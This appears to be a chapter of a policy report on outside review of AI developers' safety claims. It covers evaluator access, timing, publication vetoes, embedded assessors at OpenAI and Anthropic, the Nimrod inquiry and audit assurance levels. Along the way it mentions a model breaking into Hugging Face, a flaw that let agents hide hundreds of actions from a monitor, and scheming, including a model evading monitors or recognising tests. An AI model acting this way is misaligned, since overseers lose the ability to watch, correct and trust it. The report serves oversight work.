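By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are public or nearly ready for release. It gives deeper access when it thinks a test requires it, including to versions without safety training and, for several organisations, to the model's written reasoning. These arrangements can cover most of what a threshold reviewer needs to see, but they don't guarantee enough time to review it.

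SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before the public release, but it received four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power.

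Time was also short after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the incident, at first with two days at OpenAI's offices. Two more invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a person's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

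A developer can hand over every log and still leave a reviewer unable to check the evidence. A reviewer in that position should say how many records people read, how they picked them and what they left to software. Otherwise readers may assume that a person examined everything the reviewer was allowed to see.

### Who can stop the report

In November 2025 OpenAI published some illustrative clauses from its contracts with testers. The clauses require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything about their work. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clauses don't limit its reasons for refusing. They also make the terms of the contract confidential. Readers know about the clauses only because OpenAI chose to publish them, and a tester whose report OpenAI had blocked might not be free to mention that it needed approval.

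Anthropic held a general veto over METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions, even though METR had called the evidence in the risk report inadequate. But an unused veto can still affect a review, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften the wording without being asked.

METR negotiated better terms for a study of whether AI agents inside four companies could start running without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. However, each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. Until it approved such information for the report, it could also leave the project without anyone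 outside knowing.

A developer's right to withdraw from a review silently can distort what the public learns. Suppose outsiders begin 100 reviews, 30 of which would end in serious criticism, and developers withdraw from half of those 30. Readers see 85 reports, of which 15 (18%) are critical, when the true share is 30%. If readers knew that 15 reviews had started and then stopped, they could at least ask why. Publishing the start date of each review would provide much of the benefit of giving reviewers a right to publish, without revealing any secrets.

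METR stands by its conclusions but is unusually frank about the pressures it felt. It offered the silent exit partly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Many careful authors would cut such claims anyway, so the effect of the relationship is hard to measure.

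Another METR project had stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. They found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redacted material. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

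OpenAI's security argument was reasonable, since a detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data. The company says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

A reviewer who can't publish may still be able to reach the decision-makers. The 61-page report could have changed OpenAI's decisions even if nobody else had heard of it. For a threshold review, an unfiltered channel to the board therefore matters more than a right to publish. Publication becomes important when the executives ignore the findings.

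### The promise of access like an employee's

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the speed of AI development. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's.

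The main reason for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A model may also do serious harm inside the developer before release, and many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't inspect a training run or find out which agents the monitors miss.

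More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they would consider a credible arrangement in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It asks for at least the following:

- Developers do not own or govern the evaluating organisations, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on findings. Evaluators have full editorial control.
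- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can reach the company's board promptly and without a filter. They can publish findings and evidence after a time-limited process of redaction, which may protect only critical interests such as security and trade secrets.
- Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding survives such conclusions.
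- Evaluators get the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

Some signatories run organisations that hope to do this work, so the letter is partly a negotiating position. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of the nonprofit Transluce, signed it in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce agreed to do an assessment at OpenAI with much narrower access, which suggests that even a respected evaluator has little bargaining power. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture also appears to fail the first condition, judging by the terms they have made public, because Accenture does other business with Anthropic.

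### Testing the claim the developer makes

Apollo Research proposed a way to give embedded evaluators a definite job. Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator sets out to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims and reports the result publicly. The proposal concerns scheming, the danger that DeepMind's safety case also addressed. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue:

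1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and attacks by human experts suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about it, somebody would notice.

Having the developer state what claim its evidence supports fits a threshold review well, because the reviewer then knows which records to ask for. It also prevents the developer from answering every criticism by saying the reviewer misunderstood what the evidence was for. A fixed list of four claims leaves the developer less room to choose ones that are easy to support.

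The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose the company's monitor catches 30% of attempts. A model that made one attempt would still have a clean record 70% of the time, and a model that made three would have one 34% of the time (0.7³), if the monitor's misses are independent. A reviewer should therefore check the monitor first, and treat the clean record as almost worthless if the monitor is poor.

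Having outsiders review a model's training is the biggest change from earlier practice. Apollo Research calls this a training-run assessment. Reviewers examine intermediate versions of the model, its training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. They could find, for example, that the model was rewarded for evading a monitor. A test of the finished model might miss this if the model had also learned to recognise tests.

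### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* explains that they list four areas of work, including assessing safety cases during training, internal use and release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company also wanted time to fix flaws before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but when the flaw is in the evidence, assessors should still report what was wrong before the repair, because the company may already have relied on that evidence.

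On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms come from the parties' own announcements, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length or summarises:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and records |
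| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct unwanted behaviour | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One run; the two sides have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

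Transluce's assessment comes closest to a threshold review, because it examines the tests and not just the model. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer follow-up for early 2027 that would also cover how the results affect release decisions. METR sets its own priorities within its single run, which gives it more freedom there than the others have. Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy. It may well improve OpenAI's models, but it would be a mistake to count it as an independent check on the company's claims.

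Apollo published the most detailed terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. This is a clear improvement on the monitoring review, where the researchers could not reveal the redactions at all.

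Employees' statements are harder to use. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with staff only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step the parties call attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can report it. If no logs exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

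The rule stops an evaluator from publishing office rumors as fact. It also gives the company control over facts that exist only in people's memories, and Boeing's failed simulator session shows how important such facts can be. Apollo's right to announce a refusal should discourage OpenAI from refusing often. This right works best if Apollo can describe the subject of the question as well as the number of refusals.

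Critics objected mainly that these terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an outside team. thezvi points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

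OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Companies also worry that an assessor could carry secrets to a rival, which is a fair concern when one organisation works with several developers. That concern justifies keeping devices on the premises and searching them at the door, but it less easily justifies letting the company choose which employees assessors interview.

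These terms give readers of Apollo's reports much more to go on than readers of earlier reviews had:

| Review | Could the developer stop publication? | Could readers learn that something was missing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testers, under the 2025 clauses | Yes, by withholding written approval | Probably only with OpenAI's permission |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report | Yes, though Anthropic redacted nothing | There were no redactions to disclose |
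| METR's report on four companies | No, but a company could leave silently or redact its own information | Only if METR thought a redaction important |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | It could redact the public summary | The researchers could not disclose redactions themselves |
| Apollo on OpenAI | It may request redactions, with limits on the reasons | Yes, and Apollo can explain the effect |

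### Three dismissals

An evaluator's access also depends on whether employees feel safe helping. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, all closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in connection with an outside safety collaboration. Two of the three have linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators.

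Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to be able to dismiss somebody who shares secrets without permission, and good motives don't make every disclosure safe. The public doesn't know exactly what these researchers shared or were allowed to share, so it can't judge whether they broke a clear rule. The researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after the pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

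Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. An engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to an evaluator, and the evaluator won't know what is missing. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but do not mention the employees who talk to them. A developer could protect its staff by writing down what they may share with an embedded evaluator, naming someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day, and agreeing not to punish anyone who followed that person's advice.

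### An adviser who didn't read the reports

A reviewer with few ties to the author of a safety case can still fail. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades.

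The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written a safety case for the whole fleet. The safety case was supposed to find dangers like this one. When BAE presented the work as complete in 2004, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and it did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence.

The ministry had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, whose job included checking work of this kind. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the meeting where the ministry considered the safety case. It asked no searching questions, and later supported BAE's reports without reading them. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". He also found that people on all sides had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years.

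This arrangement looks better than most in AI on the first two questions, who selects the reviewer and who pays. BAE did not hire QinetiQ. But the ministry wanted the safety case finished, and nobody required the adviser to document its review. A simple remedy is to have reviewers sign a statement of which documents and logs they read, which premises they tried to disprove, and which hazards remain open; an adviser that had read nothing would then have had to admit it or lie.

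The fleet's long record was some evidence about the risk of a rare fire, though weak. METR reasoned similarly when it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. But METR had at least read Anthropic's argument first and said it was relying on evidence from outside that argument.

### How much an audit can promise

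Readers also need to know how far a reviewer had to trust the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At higher levels, the auditor makes fewer assumptions.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, an audit of a particular system over a limited period that relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the risks of the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues think all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company.

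For our biology test, an auditor at the lowest level might confirm that the score in the report matches the logs the company supplied, and trust the company that the logs are complete. An auditor at the second level could interview the testers and compare the logs with other internal records. Only an auditor at the highest level could rule out that somebody had deleted the bad runs and altered those records too.

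These levels don't measure independence directly. Brundage and colleagues address it separately, proposing disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want auditors to try payment arrangements that make them less dependent on the companies, the part of the problem that the Gujarat experiment addressed.

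A high assurance level isn't always worth the effort. A reviewer who wants to know whether a questionnaire could support a claim of "very low" risk needs only the questionnaire. The level matters more when the claim is that something never happened, because a company could hide an event by leaving out one file. Apollo's third claim, that a model never attempted subversion inside the company, is an example, and a reviewer doing an AAL-1 audit would still have to rely mostly on the company's word for it.

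Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. This would prevent a company from citing an audit of one model to support the release of a more capable one. They also think boards should receive the full report even when the public gets a redacted version.

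### Reviewers who arrive in time

Suppose an outside reviewer finds half of all serious flaws but finishes before the decision only a quarter of the time. That reviewer can affect 12.5% of the decisions that rest on a serious flaw. A less skilled reviewer who finds 30% of serious flaws but always finishes in time can affect 30% of those decisions. These numbers are made up, but most of the arrangements above are weaker on timing than on skill.

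| Arrangement | When the reviewer sees the evidence | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | Often only days before the decision | No |
| Review of a developer's methods | While the developer can still change them | Not as a rule |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | After release | No |
| METR's report on four companies | At intervals, whatever the companies are releasing | No |
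| OpenAI's embedded assessors | During training and internal use | Apparently not |

A methods review has already worked at OpenAI. Before the company released gpt-oss, a model that anybody can download and modify, it wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. It ran the training itself and asked outsiders to check the method and results. According to OpenAI, the reviewers spent several weeks reading records and making recommendations, and the company changed the procedure in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

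The outside reviewers could not delay the release, and OpenAI decided which advice to take. But they saw the evidence while OpenAI could still fix it, a chance METR did not have with Anthropic's survey. Checking a method may also have been easier than repeating the experiment, since few outside organisations have the equipment for such large training runs.

Embedded evaluators could routinely screen evidence before decision-makers rely on it. Because they work inside the company, they can read a test plan the day it is finished and learn that a tool crashes during a test before an executive sees the score. This helps only if their contract lets them comment on evidence as it appears. Apollo plans two reports at the end of its stages, but a company could make several decisions about training or internal use during the four months.

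The obvious fix is a clause that makes the developer wait for a written verdict on the foundations before relying on the evidence. The clause would need a deadline, like the one in FDA's filing review, and a minimum review period so that the developer couldn't hand over the logs on Friday and demand a verdict by Monday. AEF-1's figure of twenty business days may be too long to require for every decision about internal use. A developer could reserve it for models near a capability threshold and allow a few days for other models.

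Developers are unlikely to accept this soon, since a month's delay could cost a great deal and a rival might not face one. A weaker clause would still help. It would let the developer go ahead without the verdict if its board first recorded that the outside check was unfinished and named the evidence it was relying on instead. The evaluator would receive a copy and could publish its date.
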